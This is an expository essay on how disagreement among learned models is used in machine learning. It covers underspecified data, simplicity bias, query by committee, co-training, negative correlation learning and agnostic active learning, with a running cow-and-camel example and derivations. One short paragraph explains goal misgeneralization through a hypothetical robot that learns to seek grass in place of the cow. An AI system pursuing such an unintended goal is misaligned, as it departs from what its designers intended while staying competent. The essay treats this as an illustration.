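# Query by committee, co-training and negative correlation learning as precursors of diverse ensembles

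## What disagreement among learners can show, with a running example

Disagreement among learners is the extent to which several models trained for the same task give different outputs for the same input. Machine learning researchers turned it into a tool in the 1990s with query by committee (1992), co-training (1998) and negative correlation learning (1999). Since 2022, other methods have trained models to fit the same data but disagree on other data, so that a person can choose among the models.

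All of these methods start from the fact that more than one rule usually fits a finite set of examples. When two such rules give different answers and only two answers are possible, exactly one of the rules is wrong. An observer can know this without knowing the right answer, but can't tell from the disagreement which rule is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the rules are right, since both can make the same mistake.

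### Data, hypotheses and the version space

A learner is a program that builds a rule from examples. Labelled data are inputs paired with the right answer, such as photographs that a person has marked "cow" or "camel". Unlabelled data are the inputs alone. Photographs are easy to collect, but someone has to look at each one to label it. This difference in effort motivates both query by committee and co-training.

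A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps an input to a label, and a hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, defines the task as finding a hypothesis h such that h(x) = c(x) for every input x, where c is the true rule. The training examples give c(x) for only a few inputs. To label the rest, the learner must assume that a rule which fits a large enough set of training examples well will also fit other examples well. The chapter calls this assumption the inductive learning hypothesis.

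The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the class that fit every labelled example seen so far. Each new label either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in the class labels every example correctly. That hypothesis stays in the version space as long as the labels contain no errors, but a single wrong label removes it.

### Two features and four rules

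The following sections use a simplified version of an old example. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used it as a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture, most photographs of camels show desert, and a network trained on them fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used the version in which the source images show cows on grass and camels on sand.

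Each picture in the running example has only two features, the animal (cow or camel) and the background (grass or sand). In the source data, which are the labelled training examples, every cow stands on grass and is labelled "cow", and every camel stands on sand and is labelled "camel". In the target data, which come from the distribution on which the model will be used, all four combinations of animal and background are equally common.

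With four possible pictures and two labels, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The source data fix the labels of two pictures and leave the other two free, so four rules fit the data.

| Picture | Animal rule | Background rule | Both rule (cow only if both features point to cow) | Either rule (cow if at least one does) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |
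| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |

Suppose the animal determines the correct label. On the target data, the animal rule is then right every time, the background rule half the time, and the other two rules three quarters of the time. All four score 100 per cent on the source data, and a test on held-back source pictures would not separate them either. The animal and background rules differ on both mismatched pictures, which make up half of the target data. So do the both rule and the either rule. Any other pair differs on a quarter of the target data.

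A vote among the surviving rules does not settle the matter. For a cow on sand, two rules return "cow" and two return "camel", and the same happens for a camel on grass. Vidal points out in *Unbiased Learner* that when the class contains every possible rule, the surviving rules split exactly in half on every unseen input.

A narrower class can produce a majority, though a dubious one. In the Mitchell chapter, each hypothesis is a list of required feature values, all of which must hold for a positive answer. With "cow" as the positive answer, this restriction excludes the either rule and leaves three rules, two of which return "camel" for a cow on sand. The majority comes entirely from the choice of class, since no new picture has been added.

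A label is more informative. If someone labels a cow on sand as "cow", only the animal rule and the either rule remain, and a label for a camel on grass then rules out one of the two. No number of labels on matched pictures would rule out any of the rules.

### Spurious features and underspecified data

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That expectation has to come from outside the data. In the running example, animal and background predict the label equally well in the source pictures, so a learner that has only those pictures has no reason to call one of them spurious.

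Training data are underspecified when several hypotheses fit them equally well but differ on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Lee and colleagues define the corresponding set as all hypotheses whose expected error on that distribution is at most some small ε. This set is similar to the version space but looser, since it requires near-perfect performance on a distribution instead of a perfect fit to a sample.

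D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure. Their example of structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the ink. A rule that uses only the skin would fit worse. The desired rule therefore lies outside the near-optimal set, and searching that set will not find it. The cow and camel example is a case of underspecification, because the animal rule fits the training data perfectly but so does at least one other rule.

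A team can also see the difference by training the same network twice. A structural conflict should produce the same defect each time. D'Amour and colleagues instead found that training procedures identical except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights among other things, could return predictors with distinct shortcuts. The predictors performed alike on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

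### Simplicity bias

Training returns one rule even when four fit the data, so the choice must depend on something besides the data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the usual term for this, inductive bias, which means the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalize from limited examples. One form is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature.

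A linear model shows how this can happen. Its inputs are the animal, which is +A for a cow and −A for a camel, and the background, which is +B for grass and −B for sand, where A and B are the strengths of the two signals. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and returns "cow" if the sum is positive. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the weights start at zero, every source picture pushes them in the same direction, which keeps them in the ratio A to B. The sum for a cow on sand is therefore proportional to A² − B². If the background signal is stronger, the sum is negative and the model returns "camel", so it follows the background rule.

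*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a more general condition for a model of this form. If the spurious feature matches the label with probability α, the bias towards it sets in when B(2α − 1) > A. When the feature always matches the label, α is 1 and the condition becomes B > A. In the cow and camel benchmark from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the background signal is a hundred times as strong as the animal signal.

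Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration for neural networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well using that feature alone. They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training a network, they shuffled features across examples to see which ones it used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced its accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

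The same thing happened with images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy. In another test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and stopped at about 95 per cent accuracy.

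These datasets were designed to bring out the effect, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it is as widespread elsewhere. Later work suggests that the bias can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer training procedure that learns features more evenly, on digit images with an added spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and the bias favoured it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

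Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the preference switches. They model training as the choice of the predictor p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple predictor wins. With many, accuracy wins. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks moved from colour to digit shape as the data grew. They could also move too far, from digit shape to complex watermarks that predicted the label only in the training environments. Across configurations, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the sizes that the theory predicted.

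In the cows and camels example, all four rules predict the source labels perfectly, so D(p) is zero for each and N drops out of the formula. The rule with the shortest description therefore ranks first at every sample size, and more source pictures of the same kind would not help.

Training more networks would not help much either. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, and people may average the models' outputs or select one. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks also relied only on the simplest feature in their datasets. If ten networks all learn the background rule, they will all give the same wrong answer for a cow on sand. This seems to conflict with the finding that changing the seed can change the shortcut. A plausible explanation is that seeds matter when several features are about equally easy to learn, but matter little when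 one is far easier than the rest. Either way, independent training does not guarantee that the ensemble covers the version space.

### Three older uses of disagreement

In query by committee, the learner keeps several hypotheses that fit the labels so far, compares their outputs on unlabelled inputs, and requests a label for an input on which they disagree. In the running example, it requests a label for a mismatched picture, and that label eliminates two of the four rules.

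Co-training tries to reduce disagreement. It trains two learners on different views, where a view is a subset of the features that one learner receives as if it were the whole input. It then uses unlabelled data to bring their predictions into agreement, on the reasoning that both should arrive at the same label. If one learner receives the animal and the other the background, they agree on every source picture and differ on half of the target data. They could agree on all four combinations of animal and background only if both always returned the same label, which the source labels rule out. Co-training therefore depends on each view being enough to determine the label, and here the background is not.

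Negative correlation learning increases disagreement among an ensemble's members to make their average more accurate. If one member's prediction is too high and another's is too low, their errors cancel. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) cites the result behind this, a 1996 decomposition by Ueda and Nakano in which the ensemble's error falls as the covariance among its members falls. A common measure of disagreement is ambiguity, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. If "cow" is coded as 1 and "camel" as 0, the four rules give 1, 0, 0 and 1 for a cow on sand, so the mean is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 0.25. The squared error of the mean is 0.25, half the average of 0.5 for the single rules, but a prediction of 0.5 does not identify the animal.

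Query by committee and co-training check for disagreement on unlabelled inputs. Negative correlation learning, in its original form, acts on the labelled training examples, where the four rules make no errors that could cancel. Making their outputs differ on these examples would only worsen their fit.

### Diversify-then-disambiguate, and goals

The newer approach, diversify-then-disambiguate, combines parts of these earlier methods. A team trains several models to each fit the source data, while also pushing them towards different outputs on unlabelled target data. The team then uses extra information, such as labels for a few pictures on which the models differ, to choose one model.

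DivDis (Lee and colleagues) and D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues) both follow this pattern, although D-BAT also allows averaging the models. Lee and colleagues remark that labeling a single cow in the desert resolves the ambiguity, which is true if the two models are the animal rule and the background rule. If training had instead produced the both rule and the either rule, which differ on just as many pictures, the same label would select the either rule, which wrongly classifies every camel on grass as a cow.

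A goal can be underspecified in the same way as a label. Suppose engineers train a robot by rewarding it whenever it reaches a cow, in fields where cows stand on grass and the rest of the ground is bare. "Go to the cow" and "go to the grass" lead to the same movements and earn the same reward, so the robot could learn either goal. In a field where the cow stands on sand, it may walk to an empty patch of grass instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Several robots that had learned different goals would walk to different places in that field, and an observer could then ask which one was doing what the engineers wanted. However, the engineers can only run this test if they think of moving the cow off the grass.

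## Query by committee, 1992 to 1997

Query by committee is a method for choosing which unlabelled inputs are worth the cost of a label. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed it for learners that build up their training set one example at a time. Soon afterwards, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed a version with a committee of two, which repeats four steps:

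1. Take an unlabelled input at random from the stream of inputs.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space.
3. If the two give the same label, discard the input and go back to step 1.
4. If they differ, request the correct label, remove every hypothesis that contradicts it, and go back to step 1.

The original version uses a larger committee of 2k members and requests a label when exactly k vote each way. It also keeps the same committee until it finds such an input, whereas Freund and colleagues draw a new pair for each input.

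Before any labels arrive, a prior distribution gives each hypothesis a probability of being the correct one. Each label rules out some hypotheses, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. The algorithm draws each committee member at random from the remaining hypotheses according to these probabilities.

An unlabelled input splits the version space into a fraction F that returns one label and a fraction 1 − F that returns the other. The information the learner can expect from the correct label is

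H(F) = −F log F − (1 − F) log(1 − F).

The expected information from a label is largest, at one bit, when the surviving hypotheses split evenly, and zero when they all agree. Ideally the learner would pick an input that splits the version space in half, but measuring the two halves is usually impractical. Two randomly chosen committee members make this measurement unnecessary because they disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), where F is the fraction of the version space predicting one of the two labels. This probability also peaks at an even split and falls to zero when all the hypotheses agree. Larger committees bring the method closer to exact halving.

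### The threshold game

Seung and colleagues first tested the idea on a guessing game they call high-low. The correct rule is a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. Each input is a number in the same range, labeled "high" if it lies above the threshold and "low" if below. After a few labels, the version space is the interval between the largest "low" input and the smallest "high" one. Its width is V, and both the inputs and the prior are assumed to be uniform.

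A random input falls outside this interval with probability 1 − V, in which case its label is already known. The label of an input inside the interval provides half a nat of information on average (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nat). The expected gain from labeling a random input is therefore V/2 nats, which tends to zero as the interval shrinks.

With a committee, only inputs inside the interval can cause a disagreement. Their position F, as a fraction of the width, is uniform before filtering. The committee accepts an input with probability 2F(1 − F), which averages 1/3, so accepted inputs have density 6F(1 − F). The two terms of H(F) contribute equally, and the average gain is

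∫ 6F(1 − F) H(F) dF = 12 ∫ (F² − F³)(−ln F) dF = 12 (1/9 − 1/16) = 7/12 nat,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. That is 0.84 bit, against 1 bit for always asking about the midpoint.

The same density gives the shrinkage. The hidden threshold lies in the part of width F with probability F and in the other part with probability 1 − F, so the expected remaining fraction is F² + (1 − F)², or 1 − 2F(1 − F). Averaged over accepted inputs, this comes to

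1 − 12 ∫ F²(1 − F)² dF = 1 − 12/30 = 0.6.

Neither result depends on V, so the hundredth query is as useful as the first. After ten queries the expected width is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, compared with about 0.001 after ten midpoint queries. Labeling ten random points leaves an expected width of 2/12, or about 0.17. Together with the hidden threshold, they make eleven random points, which cut the range into twelve gaps of equal expected length, and the threshold borders two of them.

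A few unlucky runs pull the average width up to 0.006. A more typical width, calculated from the average information gain, is e to the power −70/12, or about 0.003. Keeping the same pair of members until they disagree, as in the original version, lowers the gain slightly, to 0.82 bit. If the two members are close together near one end of the interval, they will still eventually produce a query, but a poor one.

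Query by committee requires time to find each query as well as a label for it. Two random points in an interval of width V are on average V/3 apart, so the committee disagrees on that fraction of the stream. At a width of 0.006, the learner must examine about 500 inputs to find its next query. Seung and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the time needed to find a query grows as the inverse of the error.

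### One perceptron learning another

Their second test used perceptrons, linear classifiers that multiply each of N input numbers by a weight, add the results, and label the input by the sign of the sum. Another perceptron with unknown weights supplied the correct labels.

The possible weight vectors form a sphere, and each input corresponds to a plane that cuts the sphere through its centre. The input's label shows which side of the plane the correct vector lies on. As labels accumulate, the version space shrinks to a small patch on the sphere, and most random planes miss it. The information gained from labelling a random input therefore again tends to zero, in proportion to the error. The committee only accepts inputs whose planes pass between two of its members, and these planes always cut the patch.

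Seung and colleagues calculated the learning curves with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and compared them with simulations. With α labels per weight, the error from labelling random examples falls as 1/α, while the committee's error falls as e to the power −αI, where I is the limiting value of the information gain per query. But up to about one label per weight, the two-member committee and random labelling gave nearly the same error, presumably because almost any label is informative while the version space is large. Committees of different sizes also performed almost identically, even for relatively large α.

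### Why the inputs come from a stream

A learner that constructs its own maximally informative inputs to save time does not always reduce its error. Freund and colleagues show this with two threshold games played at once. Each input belongs to one game or the other, and the version space is a rectangle whose sides are the two remaining intervals. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the first interval gains a full bit of information from each query, but the second interval never shrinks, so the error stays above a positive constant. With a random stream, inputs from the second game keep arriving, and the committee keeps disagreeing on them until the learner requests their labels.

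Constructed inputs can also be meaningless. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997), Freund, Seung and colleagues describe an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a network constructed its own queries about handwritten characters. Many of the images contained no recognizable character, so people could not label them.

### The exponential-error theorem

The 1992 results covered two particular problems. Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby then proved a general result, which they sketched in the conference paper and gave in full in the 1997 journal article. The result uses the VC dimension, d, which measures a class's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For thresholds, d is 1.

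Suppose that d is finite and that each query yields more than g bits in expectation, whatever happened before. The journal version then states that, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the algorithm stops with an error below ε after fewer than

n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) · ln(4m₀/δ)

labels. Here m₀ is a limit on the number of unlabelled inputs, and for small ε it is

m₀ = (160(d + 1)/gε) · (ln(80(d + 1)/εδ²g))².

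The number of unlabelled inputs thus grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε), so the error ε falls exponentially with the number of labels.

If someone labelled the whole stream, the information in the first m labels would grow only about as fast as (d + 1) log m, because later labels become predictable. Each query yields more than g bits on average, so the total information from queries grows in proportion to their number. But the queries are part of the stream and cannot contain more information than all of it. The gaps between queries must therefore grow exponentially, so the members disagree more and more rarely.

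To get from rare disagreement to low error, the proof uses the assumption that the correct rule is itself a random draw from the prior. Given the labels so far, it has the same distribution as a committee member. The chance that two members disagree is then equal to the chance that one member disagrees with the correct rule, and this is the expected error. The algorithm can therefore use agreement as a signal to stop. After n queries, it stops once more than

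tₙ = (1/ε) · ln(π²(n + 1)²/3δ)

inputs in a row have caused no disagreement.

The theorem's constants are loose. For the threshold game with g = 0.84, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives limits of about 490 labels and 9.5 million unlabelled inputs, whereas the direct calculation above gives an average error below 0.01 after seven queries. The theorem's rate is more useful, since reducing ε tenfold raises the limit on labels by only about 60.

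### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the realizable case and error-free labels. Freund and colleagues call this their main unrealistic assumption, and noise needs separate treatment.

The learner must also know the prior, though the 1997 article relaxes this requirement. The learner may use a different prior, provided that no set of hypotheses is more than λ times as probable under the true prior as under the assumed one. The limit on unlabelled inputs then rises by a factor of about λ², while the limit on labels rises only by a term that depends on log λ. No finite λ works if the learner gives zero probability to a hypothesis that could be correct.

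The lower bound g is harder to establish. Freund and colleagues prove a bound of 0.672 bit, in any number of dimensions, for a problem in which each input cuts a convex version space with a plane at a uniformly random offset. In high dimensions, random planes yield little information because most of a ball's volume lies near its equator, so a typical plane leaves nearly all of it on one side. A plane that separates two random points, however, is likely to pass near the middle.

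The proven bound for perceptrons is much weaker. The proof first requires enough random labels to confine the version space to a cone. With uniform distributions, the bound is then 0.672 · α⁵ᵈ, where α is now a lower limit on the cosine of the angle from the cone's axis. With 15 dimensions and α = 0.9, this guarantees only about 0.00025 bit per query. The exponential rate still holds because any positive constant is enough, but the bound gives little indication of how many labels a real problem would need.

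Extending the result to neural networks is harder still. The conference paper argues that the 0.672-bit bound also applies to networks with smooth units once the version space is small, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a small region. The journal article proves the result only for perceptrons and leaves other classes open. *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine* (Sollich, 1996) uses statistical physics to study a simple two-layer network. Sollich found that the error again decays exponentially, at half the perceptron's rate in the limit of very large committees and networks with many hidden units. He notes, citing Freund and colleagues, that the time needed to filter queries from a stream grows exponentially with the number of examples already learned. A method of constructing queries that needs less computation gained the same information per label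 but ended with an error about 4 per cent lower, so equal information does not guarantee equal accuracy even in a well-behaved case.

Finally, the unlabelled stream must come from the distribution on which the learner will be tested. The algorithm measures disagreement on that stream, and its guarantee covers only errors on inputs from the same distribution.

### Drawing from the version space

The second step of the algorithm, drawing hypotheses at random from the version space, is the hardest to carry out. An ordinary training procedure returns one hypothesis that fits the labels, but not by sampling the consistent hypotheses with the right probabilities.

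The obvious way to sample from the version space is to draw hypotheses from the prior and discard those that contradict a label. At 0.84 bit per query, the version space after 100 queries is typically about 2⁸⁴ times smaller than at the start, so almost every draw would be discarded. In *Query by committee, linear separation and random walks*, Bachrach, Fine and Shamir note that the straightforward Monte Carlo method takes exponential time for linear classifiers, and they try to avoid this by using methods for sampling from convex bodies.

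In *Query By Committee Made Real*, Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby write that this is why nobody had implemented the original algorithm as it stood. Their solution relies on the committee having to label only one new input at a time. A linear classifier's answer on that input, and on the k inputs with known labels, depends only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the space those k + 1 inputs span. They prove that, under a uniform prior, sampling within this smaller space gives each of the two possible labels the same probability as sampling from the full version space. The problem then has at most k + 1 dimensions, however many numbers describe each input.

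Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues sampled there with a random walk called hit and run. From a point inside the version space, the walk picks a line in a random direction, finds the segment inside the space, and jumps to a uniformly random point on it. The number of steps required by the known proofs grows as the cube of the dimension, with very large constants. They used between a few hundred and a few thousand steps, so their committee members were only approximately random draws.

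The calculation needs only inner products between inputs, so it can use a kernel, a function that replaces the ordinary inner product and lets a linear method draw curved boundaries. This gives the method its name, kernel query by committee.

In a synthetic test with 15 dimensions, the method reached an error of about 0.7 per cent after 120 labels. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, had an error of about 6 per cent with 120 random labels. The committee's error after k labels was proportional to 2^(−0.76k/15), far better than the perceptron bound guarantees. The test closely met the theorem's conditions, since the correct rule was linear and the labels had no errors.

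The second test was to tell male from female faces in 1,456 photographs, which the team split in 20 different ways into 1,000 for training and 456 for testing. With 140 labels, the committee method's error was on average 3.6 percentage points below that of the support vector machine. A support vector machine trained on the photographs the committee had selected had an error between the two, so part of the gain came from the choice of photographs to label and part from the classifier. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues did not compare the committee with other methods of choosing which photographs to label. The committee selected photographs by disagreement, and the last ones it selected were unusual. They were overexposed or showed faces partly covered by scarves and sunglasses, and a person might also find some of them hard to label.

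### The four rules

In the cow and camel example, the source labels are consistent with four rules: animal, background, both and either. With a uniform prior, each has probability 1/4. For a cow on sand, two rules return "cow" and two return "camel", so two committee members drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. The same is true for a camel on grass. Each of the two labels gives one bit, and two bits are enough to identify one of the four rules.

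Suppose the stream comes from the target data, where half the pictures are mismatched. The members disagree on a quarter of the stream, so the learner makes its first query after four pictures on average. If it learns that a cow on sand is a cow, the animal rule and the either rule remain. These differ only on a camel on grass, which makes up a quarter of the stream, and two random members disagree on it half the time, so the second query comes after another eight pictures on average. The learner therefore examines about twelve pictures and requests two labels. A person who labelled every picture would need six labels on average to see both kinds of mismatched picture.

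The disagreement rates match the expected error, as the theorem requires. A random surviving rule is wrong on a quarter of the target data before any query, an eighth after one label, and none after two.

Suppose the stream comes from the source data. All four rules agree on every picture, so the learner never requests a label. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, it stops after 84 pictures and returns one of the four rules at random. The guarantee holds because all four rules classify every source picture correctly, but the returned rule's expected error on the target data is still 25 per cent.

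A lopsided prior slows the process. Suppose the learner gives the background rule a probability of 0.97 and each other rule 0.01. Two members then disagree on a cow on sand about 4 per cent of the time instead of half the time. If the four rules are in fact equally likely to be correct, λ is 25, and the theorem's limit on the number of unlabelled pictures rises about 625-fold. The learner still requests the label eventually, because it keeps drawing new members and some will not follow the background rule.

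### Committees that are not random draws

Most practical committees consist of a few models trained once. If ten networks have all learned the background rule, they never trigger a query, however long the stream. Their agreement also no longer estimates their error, because that estimate assumes the correct rule looks like one more draw from the same distribution as the networks. This assumption fails when training almost never finds the correct rule, so agreement in such a committee is not a reason to stop requesting labels.

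Simplicity bias makes such a committee likely. Shah and colleagues found that their ensembles relied only on the simplest feature, and that a network can be highly confident even when several complex features contradict the simple one. Choosing the inputs on which a single network is least confident would then miss the same pictures. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on real image sets, including one of waterbirds and landbirds, also depended on only a few combinations of the input features. When they trained further models on features that the earlier ones had not used, the resulting ensemble was more robust to random noise.

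Changing the random seed may not provide enough variety. According to *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026), networks that differ only in their seed converge to nearly identical predictions as data accumulate, whereas draws from a true posterior distribution stay different wherever uncertainty remains. One remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network. The networks learn to cancel these functions where data are plentiful but not where data are scarce, so they continue to disagree there. That disagreement could be enough to trigger a query about a cow on sand, even if no member has learned the animal rule.

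*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) also warns that duplicate models can distort the measured disagreement. With one animal model and one background model, the committee splits evenly on a cow on sand, and the vote has an entropy of one bit. With one animal model and nine copies of the background model, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, although the committee contains the same two rules.

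For some small classes, a program can list the hypotheses instead of sampling them. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) do this in *REALITrees* for small decision trees, which label an input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. They note that committees usually vary because each member is trained on a random part of the data or features, which explores the plausible hypotheses only indirectly. Their program lists every tree whose score is close to the best and gives better-scoring trees more weight in the vote. They report faster learning than with randomized committees, especially when the labels are moderately noisy. One of their tests deliberately favours an exhaustive search, since only two of its 20 features matter and a random subset can easily omit one of them.

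Even a complete list of trees depends on how the program scores them. Nguyen and colleagues penalise each tree for its errors and its number of leaves, the end points where it gives a label. In the cow and camel example, the animal rule and the background rule each need two leaves, while the both rule and the either rule need three. None makes an error on the source data, so the larger trees have a 50 per cent higher penalty and enter the committee only if the tolerance is at least that wide. With a narrower tolerance, the committee consists of the animal rule and the background rule, which disagree on every mismatched picture. The learner then needs only one label to choose between them, and may never query the second kind of mismatched picture, which it would need to detect the either rule.

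## Choosing labels by disagreement when data are noisy or misleading

The exponential saving proved for query by committee depends on a prior over hypotheses, error-free labels and a hypothesis class that contains the correct rule. The prior is the easiest of these assumptions to drop. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) described a method that uses neither a prior nor a committee. The learner requests a label for any input on which two hypotheses that fit all the labels so far disagree. They called these inputs the region of uncertainty.

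If the class contains the correct rule and the labels have no errors, every surviving hypothesis agrees with the correct rule outside this region. The error of whichever surviving hypothesis the learner returns is therefore at most the region's probability.

In the threshold game, the region is the interval that could still contain the threshold, and the learner queries any input that falls inside it. Each query leaves two thirds of the interval on average, compared with 0.6 for a two-member committee, so the expected width after ten queries is about 0.017 instead of 0.006. The learner therefore needs more labels than the committee to reach a given width, but it needs a shorter stream of inputs because it queries every input in the interval, while the committee skips two thirds of them.

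With the four cow and camel rules, the region contains both kinds of mismatched picture. On the target data, the learner first queries after two pictures on average and queries again after another four, half as many pictures as the committee needs. A lopsided prior does not delay queries, because one surviving rule that disagrees with the others is enough to trigger a query.

It is hard to find out whether such a rule exists. As a shortcut for neural networks, Cohn and colleagues first considered training one network and querying inputs where its output fell between 0.1 and 0.9. In their example, the positive inputs formed two separate areas, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds, the method had still not queried that area, because the network was confident about it despite having no positive examples from there.

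They addressed this by approximating the most specific and most general hypotheses that fit the labels, then querying inputs on which the two differ. With "cow" as the positive answer, these are the both rule and the either rule, respectively. The two rules differ on every mismatched picture, so their disagreement identifies the right pictures to label, even though neither is the animal rule.

### A-squared and noisy labels

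A single wrong label can ruin this procedure. Suppose the hidden threshold is 0.7 and a learner doing binary search queries 0.5. The labeller mistakenly answers "high" instead of "low". The learner then discards every threshold above 0.5, and the later, correct answers move its estimate towards 0.5. Its error stays near 0.2 however many more labels it requests.

Such mistakes are also more likely than the overall noise rate suggests. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that most query strategies are "noise seeking", because they favour inputs near a boundary between classes, which are often the ones people label least reliably.

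They proposed an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active") that makes no assumption about where the noise comes from. It assumes only that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The class need not contain a correct rule, so the goal is to come within ε of η, the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw random inputs from the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree, and request their labels.
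2. Use these labels to calculate a lower and an upper limit on every remaining hypothesis's error in that region.
3. Remove each hypothesis whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
4. If the region has not shrunk by half, repeat with a larger sample. Otherwise start the next round on the smaller region.

All the remaining hypotheses make the same errors outside the region, so they can differ only in their errors inside it. The algorithm stops when the uncertainty about the lowest error, multiplied by the region's probability, is at most ε. For instance, an uncertainty of 0.1 in a region that covers 1 per cent of inputs amounts to 0.001 overall.

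Suppose people mislabel a random 10 per cent of the cow and camel pictures. On mismatched pictures, the animal rule disagrees with the labels 10 per cent of the time, the both and either rules 50 per cent, and the background rule 90 per cent. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, the learner needs about 16 mismatched pictures to remove the background rule and 64 to remove the other two, with 95 per cent confidence across all four rules. Without noise it needed two labels in total. By the same inequality, a random sample of target pictures would take about 254 labels, because the matched pictures halve the gap between the rules' rates of disagreement with the labels, and the required number grows with the inverse square of that gap.

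Balcan and colleagues prove that A² never needs many more labels than ordinary random labelling. For thresholds, it keeps the exponential saving if the noise rate is small enough compared with ε. They also prove an exponential saving for linear classifiers through the origin when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere.

### The disagreement coefficient

These two cases left open how much A² would save on other problems. In 2007, Steve Hanneke introduced a quantity that answers this for many of them, the disagreement coefficient. Let h\* be the best hypothesis in the class, and let B(h\*, r) be all the hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction r of inputs. DIS(B(h\*, r)) is the set of inputs on which some members of that group disagree. As *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) defines it, the coefficient is

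θ = sup { P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r : r > 0 },

where sup means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches.

Suppose h\* is a threshold at t and inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The hypotheses within distance r of h\* are the thresholds from t − r to t + r. They disagree on the inputs between these two points, which have probability 2r, so θ = 2. In the cow and camel example, θ is also 2, because the "both" and "either" rules each differ from the animal rule on a quarter of the target data and together create disagreement on half of it.

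The number of labels the learner needs grows roughly in proportion to θ. Suppose that every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most r. To halve that limit, the learner needs roughly d/r more examples from the stream, where d is the VC dimension. At most a fraction θr of these fall in the region of disagreement, so it requests about θd labels. Reaching an error of ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is about θd log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors, compared with about d/ε for random labelling.

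The saving is large only when θ is small. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) notes that θ can always be treated as at most 1/ε, and a value that large would cancel the saving. For linear classifiers on a uniform sphere in d dimensions, θ is on the order of √d, which does not grow as ε shrinks.

### Where queries save little

Even without noise, queries help little with some hypothesis classes. Balcan and colleagues refer to examples by Sanjoy Dasgupta, and such an example is easy to build. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 equal cells, and each of 100 hypotheses returns "positive" in a different cell and "negative" everywhere else. One more hypothesis always returns "negative". A negative answer rules out only one cell. Checking the cells one at a time finds a randomly placed positive cell after about 50 labels on average, while random labelling takes about 100. Both numbers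 grow in proportion to the number of cells, so queries still only halve the labels needed.

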